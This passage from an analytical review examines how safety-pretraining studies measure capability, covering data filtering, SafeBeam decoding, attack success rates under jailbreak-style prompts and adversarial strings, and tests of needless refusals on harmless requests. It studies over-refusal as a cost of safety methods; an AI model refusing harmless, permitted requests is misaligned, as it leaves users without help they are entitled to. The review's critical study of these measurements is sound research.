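Sam and colleagues varied when the interventions began and reported that starting them earlier seemed to raise capability. Their seven benchmarks include the same two free-answer tests. The table again shows free-answer and multiple-choice results separately, and adds the average without TriviaQA.

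| Interventions begin | Five multiple-choice tests | TriviaQA | GSM8K | All seven | Without TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 48.1% | 12.7% | 7.4% | 37.2% | 41.3% |
| After 20% of training | 48.2% | 10.0% | 6.1% | 36.7% | 41.2% |
| After 60% of training | 47.5% | 5.8% | 5.5% | 35.6% | 40.5% |
| Never (safe text only) | 48.4% | 6.0% | 4.9% | 36.1% | 41.1% |

The model with interventions from the start beats the safe-only model by an average of 1.1 points across all seven benchmarks. Most of that lead comes from TriviaQA, which tests factual recall and where its score is about double the safe-only model's. Without TriviaQA, the lead shrinks to about 0.2 points. On the five multiple-choice tests, the model with interventions is slightly behind on average, and both models score 42.9% on ARC-Challenge. Someone who used only multiple-choice tests would therefore conclude that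 the interventions made no difference.

Sam and colleagues attribute the gain to efficient learning from high-quality synthetic text. If that text had taught the model many more facts, its scores on science questions might have improved too. But the ARC-Challenge scores are equal, and on OpenBookQA the model with interventions from the start scores 42.6%, against 42.8% for the safe-only model. Perhaps the synthetic text taught mostly history and current affairs, which quizzes cover but science tests don't.

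The larger problem is that the two papers report opposite effects from nearly the same comparison, between a model trained only on safe text and one that also received the interventions throughout training. Sam and colleagues say their from-the-start condition directly mirrors Maini and colleagues' original setup, and they reuse its synthetic datasets. In the original paper, the interventions lower TriviaQA scores from 34.6% to 33.3% and GSM8K scores from 5.7% to 4.7%. In Sam and colleagues' paper, they raise TriviaQA scores from 6.0% to 12.7% and GSM8K scores from 4.9% to 7.4%.

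It is also unclear whether the later paper measures an effect of timing, because a model that receives the interventions earlier also receives more synthetic text in total. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that timing itself matters because their main results, which concern safety, don't improve steadily with the amount of synthetic text. That argument doesn't apply to capability, since GSM8K scores rise at every step as the amount increases, and TriviaQA scores rise at every step but one. For these two tests, the amount of synthetic text would explain the scores about as well as its timing.

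### Why do the two papers disagree about TriviaQA?

The difference in level matters more than the opposite directions. The table compares the matching pairs of models on the seven benchmarks both papers used.

| Benchmark | All interventions: Maini and colleagues | All interventions: Sam and colleagues | Safe text only: Maini and colleagues | Safe text only: Sam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
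| ARC-Challenge | 45.8% | 42.9% | 46.4% | 42.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.0% | 19.7% | 20.2% | 21.6% |
| GSM8K | 4.7% | 7.4% | 5.7% | 4.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 40.2% | 42.6% | 39.6% | 42.8% |
| PIQA | 76.3% | 76.6% | 75.2% | 75.1% |
| TriviaQA | 33.3% | 12.7% | 34.6% | 6.0% |
| WinoGrande | 60.6% | 58.8% | 58.6% | 59.4% |

The matching models differ by 20.6 points on TriviaQA with the interventions and 28.6 without them, but by at most 3.5 points on each of the other six benchmarks. TriviaQA also accounts for 4.1 points of the 6.6-point gap between the two papers' published averages for safe-only models. About 2.7 points come from ARC-Easy and MMLU, which only the earlier paper used, and the differences on the other six benchmarks almost cancel out.

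Random variation between training runs can't explain gaps this large, since even the highest estimate of seed variance for tests with generated answers was under 2 points. A real difference in knowledge is also hard to believe, because the later safe-only model would need to have less than a fifth of the earlier one's factual recall while scoring within 0.1 points of it on PIQA. Both papers describe models of 1.7 billion parameters trained on the SmolLM2 mixture with the same training software and settings, so the gaps are more likely to come from the testing than from the training.

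The number of solved examples in the prompt is the most plausible difference. Sam and colleagues used the default settings of Biderman and colleagues' LM Evaluation Harness, with five solved examples for GSM8K and none for the other six benchmarks. Maini and colleagues use the harness's benchmark names, such as "arc_challenge", which suggests that they used the same library but doesn't show which settings they chose.

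A model that has only been pretrained may respond to a bare question by writing another question or a paragraph on the subject. A few solved examples show it that a short answer should follow. Leaving them out would hurt TriviaQA scores but do much less harm to multiple-choice scores, because the model usually writes nothing in those tests. It wouldn't affect GSM8K scores, because that test included five examples. The table matches this pattern, although the GSM8K scores are too low to be strong evidence.

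Two earlier results count against this explanation. GPT-3 gained only about 7 points on TriviaQA from solved examples, and SmolLM2's developers report 36.7% for their finished model without solved examples. GPT-3 was far larger, and SmolLM2 was trained on far more text, so either may have depended less on examples for the form of the answer. Still, these results show that leaving out the examples need not lower a score by 20 points.

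The rule for accepting an answer could matter as much, since a strict rule rejects answers in full sentences that a lenient one might accept. Instruction-tuned models often answer in full sentences, so testing after instruction tuning could increase the effect. Neither paper states whether it measured capability before or after instruction tuning.

The warning token that marks unsafe passages is a less likely cause. A model that inserted the token into its answers could fail a strict match, and Sam and colleagues, who trained some models with the token and some without, don't state which kind they used for their capability table. But the safe-only model was trained on no unsafe passages, and therefore no warning tokens, and its score is furthest below its counterpart's.

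The published details don't settle the matter, and Sam and colleagues don't comment on the difference. Testing the same checkpoints with no examples and with five, and scoring the answers under both a strict and a lenient rule, would probably settle it. If the models differ only in the form of their answers, the 6.7-point gap between early intervention and safe text alone should mostly disappear once they have examples to imitate. If it remains, the synthetic text probably did teach additional facts.

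The refusal dialogues are one reason to suspect that the scores reflect the form of the answers rather than knowledge, because they give a model practice in responding directly to a question. Models that saw more of them might do better with a bare question even if they knew no more. But the model whose interventions began after 60% of training still had 240 billion tokens of training left and scored 5.8%, slightly below the safe-only model. If practice with dialogues were enough, that model should have benefited too. For now, the TriviaQA scores in the later paper are weak evidence of either a gain or a loss of knowledge, and most of the apparent advantage of early intervention depends on them.

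### General knowledge after filtering one subject

Both of those studies removed or rewrote many kinds of harmful text, whereas the filters in *Deep Ignorance* target only biological threats. *Deep Ignorance* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The final stage of training, which covered the last 50 billion tokens, used more academic text and more examples of following instructions.

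The researchers used two filters. The strict one removes every document that contains at least two of 6,178 listed terms, such as the names of viruses and laboratory methods. The lenient one passes those documents to a classifier and removes only the ones it flags. Applying either filter to either stage gives four filtered models, which the table compares with the unfiltered baseline.

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in final stage | MMLU | PIQA | HellaSwag | LAMBADA | Average |
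|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 44.9% | 76.4% | 55.8% | 47.1% | 56.1% |
| Strict | Strict | 43.2% | 75.7% | 55.9% | 47.3% | 55.5% |
| Strict | Lenient | 44.8% | 76.9% | 55.8% | 54.1% | 57.9% |
| Lenient | Lenient | 43.9% | 78.4% | 55.4% | 51.8% | 57.4% |
| Lenient | Strict | 43.2% | 77.2% | 55.7% | 48.9% | 56.2% |

Averaged over the four tests, the filtered models score at most half a point below the baseline and up to nearly two points above it. But almost all of the largest gain comes from LAMBADA, a last-word prediction test and the only one of the four without answer options. The model with the strict filter followed by the lenient one scores 7.0 points above the baseline on LAMBADA. Without that test, the filtered models' averages range from 0.8 points below the baseline to 0.2 above.

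There is no obvious reason why removing text about pathogens should help a model finish passages of ordinary prose. Allen-Zhu found that LAMBADA scores varied by up to 4 points between seeds in smaller models, so chance may account for a good part of the rise in LAMBADA scores. LAMBADA tests whether a model can follow a passage, because the clues to the missing word are in the text, so it can't replace a recall test such as TriviaQA. No test of free recall supports the claim of "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities".

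The MMLU scores show a small but fairly regular loss. The two models with the strict filter in the final stage lose 1.7 and 1.8 points, while the two with the lenient filter in that stage lose 0.1 and 1.0. The final stage may supply much of the academic knowledge that MMLU tests, which would explain this pattern. Academic papers and encyclopedia articles provided about 30% of that stage's tokens, and the strict filter removed 9.4% of its documents, compared with 5.0% for the lenient filter.

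Some of this loss may be in biology, which would be less surprising than a loss in law or history. The researchers classify four of MMLU's 57 subjects as biological: virology, medical genetics, high-school biology and college biology. If every subject counted equally, scores in those four would have to fall by about 24 points on average to account for the whole 1.7-point loss. That would bring them close to chance, so the strict filter probably reduced scores in other subjects too, unless the difference is partly noise.

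### A deliberate loss measured in two formats

It is usually hard to tell whether a multiple-choice test has missed a loss of capability, because nobody knows how much the model really lost. The filtered subject is a useful exception, because the researchers intended their models to lose knowledge of biological threats and measured that loss both with and without showing the models the answer options.

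They used questions from WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biological knowledge that could be relevant to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test. To make guessing harder, they dropped every question that three larger models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. For their other format, full-text scoring, they used 1,076 questions that make sense without a list of options.

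With the options in view, the baseline scored 43.0% and the model with the strict filter in both stages scored 35.4%. With full-text scoring, they scored 36.3% and 24.4%. Chance is 25% in both formats, so the filter removed about 42% of the above-chance accuracy with the options in view and all of it with full-text scoring. The two sets contain different questions, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a researcher who used only the familiar format, with the options in view, would conclude that the model had kept more than half of what it knew.

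Seeing the options may let a model use clues that require little knowledge of the subject. In another experiment, the researchers trained filtered models on documents about biological threats that a language model had rewritten to be wrong. Training on these documents often raised scores on the biothreat tests. False statements shouldn't teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit patterns in the questions.

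The same clues could hide an unintended loss of knowledge. Most of the evidence that safety pretraining preserves knowledge comes from tests in which the model sees the answer options or ranks them. If such a test detects less than half of a deliberate loss, a small change on MMLU may correspond to a larger loss of usable knowledge. The gap is unlikely to be exactly the same size for ordinary school subjects, because their questions and clues differ.

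### What happens to neighbouring subjects

A filter for one subject is most likely to damage a model's knowledge of closely related subjects. The list of terms in *Deep Ignorance* includes "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "hematopoiesis", the formation of blood cells. Documents that mention two such terms may be ordinary medical or biological writing. About a third of the documents in a test collection contained the targeted knowledge. The list flagged 98% of those, but more than half of all the documents it flagged were harmless.

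The researchers recognized this risk and set aside MMLU's high-school and college biology questions to test knowledge worth keeping. They plot those scores on a chart instead of listing them with the other results. They report no apparent net loss of ability outside biology, which doesn't establish how much ordinary biology the filter removed. They also warn that removing so much text could affect the models in ways that standard benchmarks don't reveal.

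*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* examines this boundary more directly. The researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology, as a harmless stand-in for separating dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu and compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. They tested how well the models predicted scientific text, answered multiple-choice questions, and gave free-form answers.

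On the multiple-choice tests, the largest models trained with token filtering scored slightly lower than the baseline in biology but no differently in other sciences and in non-scientific subjects. This is consistent with filtering doing less damage to subjects less related to the filtered one.

Free-form answers broadly agree with the multiple-choice results on general ability. The filtered models showed no major loss on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, after medical questions were excluded. On medical knowledge, free-form answers showed the differences between filters more clearly. All of the filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, which left little room to compare the filters. When the models answered common health questions in their own words, filtering tokens made correct answers at least ten times rarer, while filtering documents had a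 milder effect. The exact ratios depend on the grader, which was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.

The researchers asked for free-form answers to health questions and general instructions, but not to questions about biology, the one retained subject where multiple-choice scores had dropped. A small loss of recognition in biology might come with a larger loss of recall, as it did for biological threats, or with no loss of recall.

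Text prediction partly fills this gap because it gives a continuous score that works even for small models. The researchers measured how well models predicted biology papers. They had tried the question-answering benchmarks on models below 1.8 billion parameters, but the baselines were too weak to show whether filtering had any effect. With text prediction, they could see that models with 521 million parameters got worse at predicting the kind of text filtering was meant to keep as the share of all tokens removed rose from 3% to 50%. For the same reduction in medical ability, filtering tokens harmed the prediction of biology papers less than filtering documents did.

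The study also converts such changes into amounts of training compute, a unit that a developer could use. For each filtered model, the researchers calculated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. At the largest size, removing tokens made training on medicine about 7,000 times less efficient, compared with about 30 times for removing documents. They report this as a measure of success, but the same calculation on biology papers would measure the unwanted loss of capability. A result of 1.05 would mean that the filter had wasted about 5% of the training compute for biology.

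In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic filtered a wider range of dangerous subjects. They removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained new models on what remained. They report that accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the random baseline, while beneficial capabilities were preserved. According to a third-party summary of the paper, accuracy on the harmful test fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, and the tests of beneficial capabilities covered MMLU, code and prose.

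The two figures for the harmful test describe the same change. If chance level is 25%, the model went from 8.7 points above chance to 5.8, a drop of one third. Researchers seldom describe losses of useful ability this way. On the same scale, the strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 9% of the baseline's above-chance accuracy on MMLU, which sounds more serious than the same loss stated as 1.7 points. Reporting intended losses as a share of above-chance accuracy and unintended losses in points makes a filter look more precise than it is.

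Coding and prose-writing tests are sensible additions to MMLU because they require the model to produce an answer rather than choose one. But they measure little knowledge of chemistry or nuclear physics, where filtering out weapons-related text would probably reduce capability the most. MMLU includes such subjects, but a 10-point loss in each of four of its 57 subjects would lower an equally weighted average by only 0.7 points. To find out whether the model kept its knowledge of ordinary chemistry, a developer would need separate chemistry scores, preferably including some questions without answer options.

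## Were the safest configurations also tested for ordinary usefulness?

Capability scores can support a claim that safety pretraining preserves capability only if they come from the same model, used in the same way, as the safety scores. The abstract of Maini and colleagues' published paper reports in one sentence that attack success falls from 38.8% to 8.4% and that performance on general tasks does not fall. In their April 2025 preprint, these two results come from different configurations.

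The table shows which tests the preprint reports for each configuration. The attack success rates were measured after safety tuning and further training on GSM8K.

| Configuration | Attack success rate | Nine capability benchmarks | Test for needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% | Yes | Yes |
| Safest data only | 43.8% | Yes | No |
| With rephrasing | 33.6% | Yes | No |
| With rephrasing and refusals | 25.1% | No | No |
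| With rephrasing, refusals and moral education | 20.0% or 23.0% | Yes | Probably |
| The same, with warning tags and SafeBeam | 8.3% | No | No |

For the fifth configuration, Maini and colleagues give an attack success rate of 20.0% in the text but 23.0% in two charts. Changes to the training text alone lower attack success by 16 to 19 points, a little over half of the total reduction, and the capability table covers those changes. The other 12 to 15 points depend on the warning tags and on SafeBeam, which steers the model away from the tag as it generates answers. The preprint has no capability scores for the tags and SafeBeam together. A developer could fairly cite an attack success rate of 20% to 23% with a nearly unchanged benchmark average, which is still a large gain in safety.

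The released model also seems to have the configuration tested in the capability table. The checkpoint name in locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct* lists rephrasing, refusals and moral education, but not tags. If the name is complete, the model was trained without the tags SafeBeam relies on, and a developer who downloaded it shouldn't expect the 8% figure.

The timing study has a similar gap. Sam and colleagues measured capability with their testing library's default settings, which do not include SafeBeam. Even if the models in their table had learned the tags, the scores would not measure SafeBeam's effect on answers.

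### How SafeBeam chooses words

The tag appears only in unsafe passages during pretraining, so the probability a model assigns to it at each point estimates how unsafe the text has become.

SafeBeam uses this estimate in a modified beam search. An ordinary beam search keeps several draft answers. At each step it extends each draft with several possible next tokens, ranks the extended drafts by their total probability and keeps the best few. Before this ranking, SafeBeam looks up the probability that the tag would come next after each extended draft, and discards the half of the drafts where that probability is highest. Sam and colleagues kept 10 drafts and generated up to 256 tokens.

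SafeBeam compares the extended drafts' tag probabilities with one another, so it discards half of the drafts at every step, even if the request is harmless and every probability is close to zero. Suppose the software has one draft answer to the question about 7 boxes of 12 pencils and considers 84, 82, 74 and 94 as the next token. The model gives 84 by far the highest probability. But if the tag's probability is 0.002% after 84 and 74 and 0.001% after the other two, SafeBeam discards the right answer over a meaningless difference. With ten drafts, another draft leading to 84 would often survive, but the rule doesn't guarantee it.

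SafeBeam also takes more computation than an ordinary beam search, because the model has to process every extended draft before the software can discard any. With 10 drafts and 10 candidate tokens for each, the model performs 100 evaluations per step instead of 10. Maini and colleagues call the check lightweight but report no speed measurements.

They tried inserting the tag at rates of 3%, 5% and 10%, and chose 5% because it gave the lowest attack success rate. They don't report capability or needless refusals at any of these rates, so a different rate might have offered a better balance between safety and usefulness.

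### A cost that multiple-choice scores can't show

In a multiple-choice test scored by probability, the model writes nothing, so SafeBeam has no drafts to discard and the scores are the same with or without it. Such a test could reveal damage from training on the tags, but not from avoiding them during generation.

Only two of the nine benchmarks, GSM8K and TriviaQA, have the model write its own answers, so only they could show damage from SafeBeam. GSM8K scores are already too low to fall far, so any sizable drop would have to appear in TriviaQA. If SafeBeam lowered the TriviaQA score by 9 points and changed nothing else, the nine-benchmark average would fall by 1 point.

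Attack success rates can't show whether the safest configurations remained useful, because worse answers can also lower the rate. Maini and colleagues used the judge from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, with slightly modified instructions. The judge counts an answer as harmful only if it is unambiguous and reasonably full, so vague or very short answers do not count. This is sensible for measuring danger, since a garbled recipe for a weapon is of little use to anyone. But if SafeBeam made a model's answers vaguer on every subject, both the model's attack success rate and its usefulness would fall. Some of the drop in attack success rate from 23.0% to 8.3% could therefore come from a loss of capability.

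Part of the drop might also come from beam search itself. For the standard condition, Sam and colleagues sampled at random from the ten most likely tokens at each step and averaged over five answers, and they say their settings match the original study's. SafeBeam always gives the same answer to a given request. If a model refuses a request in four of five random samples, its attack success rate on that request is 20%, but a search for its most likely answer might return a refusal every time. Neither study reports an ordinary beam search on the same model, which would separate the effect of the tags from the effect of the search.

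### Harmless requests and needless refusals

Over-refusal means refusing requests that are harmless. It is a loss of usefulness that the nine benchmarks are unlikely to detect, because their questions seldom resemble harmful requests. Maini and colleagues tested for it with PHTest, a set of requests that touch on sensitive subjects, and sampled 300 of those labelled harmless. GPT-4o-mini then put each answer into one of four categories:

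- compliant and helpful
- compliant but unhelpful
- partial refusal
- full refusal

*Safety Pretraining: Toward the Next Generation of Safe AI* compares standard pretraining with safety pretraining in a bar chart that has no printed counts and no bar for SafeBeam. In the text, it concludes that safety pretraining doesn't seem to cause over-refusal or reduce helpfulness, and the chart's caption goes further, describing the safer model as more helpful. In its introduction, however, the paper reports modest effects on helpfulness through over-refusal, citing the same results.

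With 300 requests, a modest effect would be hard to detect. The table gives 95% margins in percentage points, calculated with the usual formula for the standard error of a proportion. The last column assumes that both models have roughly the same refusal rate and that each is tested on a separate sample of requests.

| Refusal rate | Margin for one model | Margin for the difference between two models |
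|---|---|---|
| 5% | ±2.5 | ±3.5 |
| 10% | ±3.4 | ±4.8 |
| 20% | ±4.5 | ±6.4 |
| 50% | ±5.7 | ±8.0 |

If safety pretraining raised the refusal rate from 10% to 13%, the safer model would refuse about 39 of the 300 requests and the baseline about 30, a gap well within the margin of error. Researchers would need about 1,800 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Giving both models the same 300 requests would shrink the margin for the difference to 3.6 points if one refused and the other complied on 10% of them.

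### How one set of answers can support both readings

The introduction may refer to the model with SafeBeam. Maini and colleagues' instructions to the judge, printed in the appendix, include a fifth label for answers containing the warning tag, although the main text mentions only four labels. They had evidently prepared to judge models that could produce the tag, and they may have seen more refusals in results they left out of the chart. The sentence in the introduction may also be left over from an earlier draft.

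But the four categories could lead to both readings even if no results are missing. The table shows invented counts for two models that each answer 300 requests.

| Category | Baseline | Safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant and helpful | 250 | 255 |
| Compliant but unhelpful | 30 | 15 |
| Partial refusal | 5 | 15 |
| Full refusal | 15 | 15 |

The safer model gives helpful answers more often (85.0% against 83.3%), but it refuses more often if partial refusals count (10.0% against 6.7%). If only full refusals count, the refusal rate is the same. A researcher could describe these results as an improvement, a modest decline or no effect. Neither difference would be statistically significant.

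The judge's instructions also determine what counts as a refusal. An answer that only offers alternatives is a full refusal, so a model that is asked how to smash a piñata and suggests decorating it instead has refused. This matters for safety pretraining because the refusal dialogues in the training data teach the model to suggest constructive alternatives. A judge with more lenient instructions might count the same suggestions as help. The instructions have no category for answers that include a moral lecture, so the judge should mark such an answer as helpful if it is otherwise on topic, even if the lecture would annoy a user.

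GPT-4o-mini will also mislabel some answers, and Maini and colleagues report no comparison of its labels with human ones. If it caught 90% of refusals and wrongly flagged 5% of other answers, a true increase of 3 percentage points would appear as about 2.6. It would be more serious if its error rates differed between models, for example because it mistook the safer model's warnings for partial refusals. That could create a false difference or hide a real one.

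A high helpfulness score is weak evidence of capability. The judge is supposed to accept any relevant attempt to help, so a model that had lost knowledge but was still willing to answer could give wrong answers and earn the top label.

The choice of requests matters as much as the choice of judge. PHTest is a demanding test of over-refusal because its harmless requests resemble harmful ones. Ordinary users make such requests less often, so a model that needlessly refuses 10% of PHTest might refuse hardly any everyday requests. PHTest is therefore useful for testing whether a model can recognize harmless intent. A sample of everyday requests would better show how often the model's refusals would annoy its users.

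### The one usefulness test with SafeBeam

Sam and colleagues tested their models on everyday requests from the instruction set Alpaca, both with and without SafeBeam. GPT-4o-mini again judged the answers. They added a fifth category for SafeBeam, "shortcircuit", for answers that ended because the model had produced the warning tag.

With ordinary sampling, models whose interventions began at the start or after 20% of training complied with harmless requests slightly more often than the others. With SafeBeam, earlier interventions instead led to modestly more over-refusal. Starting at the beginning also gave SafeBeam models the lowest attack success rates on plain harmful requests, so by that measure the safest configuration did lose some usefulness. The size of that loss relative to ordinary pretraining is unknown, because none of the models were trained on unaltered data. Which configuration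 is safest also depends on the attack. When the researchers added strings of text optimized to make each model comply, the SafeBeam models whose interventions began after 20% or 60% of training resisted better than the one whose interventions began at the start.

Sam and colleagues also report that a larger share of the answers that were not refusals were helpful when the interventions began early. They suggest that early training ties the tag more closely to text that is really unsafe, so SafeBeam filters more precisely and the drafts it keeps are better.

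The percentage of answers that are helpful, excluding refusals, can rise without any answer getting better. Suppose one model responds to 100 requests with 80 helpful answers, 15 unhelpful ones and 5 refusals, while another gives 79 helpful answers, 10 unhelpful ones and 11 refusals. The percentage rises from 84% to 89%, although users receive one fewer helpful answer. This could happen if the second model refused requests that it would otherwise have answered badly. The percentage of all requests that receive a helpful answer is a better measure, because refusing cannot raise it.

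The extra category also complicates the count of refusals. Sam and colleagues point out that a developer could replace an answer cut short by the tag with a standard refusal message. A user with a harmless request would then get a refusal, whatever label the judge had given the original answer. Leaving these cases out of the over-refusal rate would understate how much SafeBeam reduces usefulness. For harmful requests, the same interruption improves the safety score, because the HarmBench judge doesn't count very short answers as harmful.

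## Does the comparison change if models are fine-tuned before they are tested?

A benchmark score also depends on the training a model receives between pretraining and the test. Maini and colleagues probably tested their models straight after pretraining, while Tice and colleagues tested theirs after post-training. A third option is to fine-tune every model on the benchmark's own training questions before testing it. A comparison of the same two models can have a different result under each method.

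### What each method measures

A few-shot score mixes knowledge with familiarity with the format of the test. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and can express a fraction f of those answers in the required form. If it guesses on the rest and the chance level is c, its expected score is

s = c + (1 − c) × k × f

Fine-tuning on the task should bring f close to 1 for every model, so the remaining differences should come mostly from k. The table gives an invented example with four answer options.

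| Model | Knowledge (k) | Format skill (f) | Few-shot score | Score after fine-tuning (f = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40% | 50% | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| Safer model | 36% | 60% | 41.2% | 52.0% |

A safer model could lose a tenth of its knowledge and still score higher in a few-shot test because it is better at the format. Refusal dialogues in the pretraining data might cause this by giving the model practice at answering questions.

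Like practice questions, fine-tuning can hide a loss by restoring facts that a filter removed. The two models would then score the same, although a developer who used the filtered model without fine-tuning it on that subject would still have the weaker model. Fine-tuning also adds random variation, which reached 7.7 points in Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three runs.

General instruction tuning falls between these two methods. It teaches a model to respond to requests, but it may do little to prepare the model for a particular test format.

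### How much preparation changes rankings

Developers increasingly add material that resembles benchmark tasks to their pretraining data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They distinguish it from training on leaked test questions and don't consider it malpractice, but they argue that it can make one family of models look better than another. They propose fine-tuning all models on the same task data before comparing them.

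In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied this correction to 61 released models, with up to 14 billion parameters each, on 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model on each benchmark for five epochs (passes through the training questions) at three learning rates, and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions. They ranked the models on every benchmark with and without fine-tuning.

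To compare two rankings, they used Kendall's τ. For any pair of models, two benchmarks either agree or disagree about which model is better, and

τ = (agreements − disagreements) / number of pairs

The average τ between benchmarks was 0.52 without fine-tuning and 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks ordered, on average, about 76% of model pairs the same way before fine-tuning and 88% afterwards. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

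The change was especially large for Natural Questions Open, a free-answer quiz similar to TriviaQA. Its average τ with the other benchmarks, which are mostly multiple-choice tests, rose from 0.23 to 0.74. In the chart for this quiz, the open model Qwen1.5-14B placed 50th without fine-tuning, one place below a GPT-2 model with 335 million parameters. After fine-tuning, Qwen1.5-14B placed 14th and the GPT-2 model 57th. The larger model evidently had the knowledge, or could acquire it quickly, but didn't give its answers in the expected form before fine-tuning.

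This makes it seem even less likely that differences in knowledge explain the gaps of more than 20 points on TriviaQA between matching models from Maini and colleagues and from Sam and colleagues. If the gaps came from the form of the answers, fine-tuning both sets of models on quiz questions should close most of them.

Zhang and colleagues did not test a safety intervention, and none of their 61 models was safety-pretrained. Their models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so much of the agreement comes from pairs of models with very different abilities. A safety comparison usually concerns a difference of a point or two between models of the same size, and a high average τ doesn't show that fine-tuning would make such a small difference easier to see.

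Seven of the nine benchmarks in Maini and colleagues' table are among the 24. Trying the method on all seven, with two checkpoints and three learning rates, would take 42 short fine-tuning runs, which is far less work than pretraining another model.

Researchers might not need to fine-tune models to compare them. Zhang and colleagues tested how well models predicted articles, forum posts and papers from 2025, which none of the models could have seen. For models without instruction tuning, these scores, measured before any fine-tuning, were a good guide to rankings after it, with an average τ of 0.78. For instruction-tuned models, the average was only 0.51. In a safety comparison, text-prediction scores could also reflect differences in style, as bits-per-byte scores on benchmark answers can.

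### An early comparison that used both methods

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested models with and without fine-tuning several years before the recent safety pretraining studies. They trained each 124-million-parameter model on 3.32 billion tokens with one of three aims: less offensive text, less personal information, or Python code that follows a standard style guide. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of the training text.

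"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" compared ordinary pretraining with five alternatives. Filtering discarded the documents with the worst average ratings and repeated the others to keep the number of training tokens constant. Conditional training kept all the documents but put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence, so that a user could later request good text. The other three methods changed the training objective to either lower the probability of badly rated text or give more weight to well-rated text.

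Conditional training worked best overall. It reduced the average toxicity score of the generated text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. To find out what this cost, the researchers measured capability in three ways:

- **Similarity to a stronger model:** how much less probability the model gave to text written by GPT-3 than GPT-3 itself did. For code, the stronger model was Codex, which OpenAI had trained for programming.
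- **Tests without examples or fine-tuning:** LAMBADA for models trained on ordinary text, and HumanEval, a set of programming problems, for models trained on code.
- **Fine-tuned tests:** the average score on GLUE, a collection of sentence-classification tasks, after fine-tuning on each task separately.

For the models trained on ordinary text, results on LAMBADA and GLUE broadly agreed. Conditional training slightly beat ordinary pretraining on LAMBADA and came closest to it on GLUE. The other methods mostly lost accuracy on LAMBADA, especially when the aim was to reduce toxicity, and lagged further behind on GLUE. The next closest method on GLUE was filtering in the toxicity experiments and pushing down the probability of bad text in the personal information experiments. Most methods therefore still reduced capability after fine-tuning, but conditional training reduced it very little.

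The two methods gave different results for code. Measured by similarity to Codex, filtering reduced capability more than any other alternative to ordinary pretraining. But when each model had 100 attempts at every HumanEval problem, filtering was the only alternative that matched ordinary pretraining. Conditional training did no better on HumanEval than three of the other alternatives, and worse than some. Korbak and colleagues had warned that the similarity measure favours models trained in the same way as the stronger model used for comparison, and that a model's text can change without affecting its performance on practical tasks. They didn't run GLUE on the code models because it tests natural language, so fine-tuned scores can't help resolve the difference.

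They fine-tuned each model three times on every GLUE task and reported the spread as error bars. These show how much the results vary between fine-tuning runs, but not between pretraining runs. GLUE also doesn't test text generation, so a model that had become worse at writing could still score well.

### Safety labels after instruction tuning

Li and colleagues tested capability only after instruction tuning, because their method depends on that tuning. In Safety Reflection Pretraining, a small classifier labels each segment of up to about 100 words as safe or unsafe, and names the type of harm if there is one. The training text ends after an unsafe label, which teaches the model to stop. The instruction data contain the same kind of label, so the model keeps checking its own answers when people use it.

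The main models had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. When an attacker supplied the first few words of a harmful answer, the baseline continued with unsafe content in 64.2% of cases and the model with labels in 7.5%.

The table gives the capability results and those for the instruction-tuned version of SafeLM, the model Maini and colleagues released. The first row averages ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA and PIQA. For the next two rows, GPT-5.4-mini judged answers to 300 everyday requests. The win rate is the share of answers it preferred to those of an older OpenAI model.

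| Test | Baseline | With safety labels | SafeLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six multiple-choice tests | 47.56% | 46.77% | 51.73% |
| Win rate | 23.33% | 22.33% | 38% |
| Helpful answers | 93.67% | 96.00% | 88.66% |
| IFEval, strict scoring | 27.36% | 28.10% | 13.12% |

Li and colleagues describe the model with labels as comparable to the baseline, which is fair given how close the scores are. The labels lowered the multiple-choice average by 0.8 points. Assuming the usual test sizes, the limited number of questions alone gives that gap a standard error of up to about 0.8 points, so the 95% interval could run from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 0.8. Seed variance would widen it. The differences on the other tests are also small. The model with labels had three fewer wins in 300, seven more helpful answers, and about four more correct responses to the 541 prompts in IFEval.

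These tests cover more than most of the earlier ones because they include written answers and instruction following, but none tests factual recall. Instruction tuning may also have reduced some differences that were present after pretraining. Scores from before the tuning would show whether it did.

### A loss that fine-tuning did not repair

MedSafetyWorld, Li and colleagues' artificial world of drugs, shows more directly what fine-tuning can and can't repair. It contains forward statements, which go from a drug to its effect, and reverse statements, which go from an effect to a drug that causes it. Either kind can involve a safe or an unsafe effect. Only reverse statements about unsafe effects count as harmful, because a user could learn from them how to injure someone. Forward statements about unsafe effects are ordinary warnings about side effects.

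As mentioned earlier, removing every statement about unsafe effects, including the warnings, lowered accuracy on harmless questions to 53.89%, from 73.46% for a baseline trained on all four kinds of statement. The researchers had fine-tuned both models on questions and answers before testing them, so the loss remained after fine-tuning.

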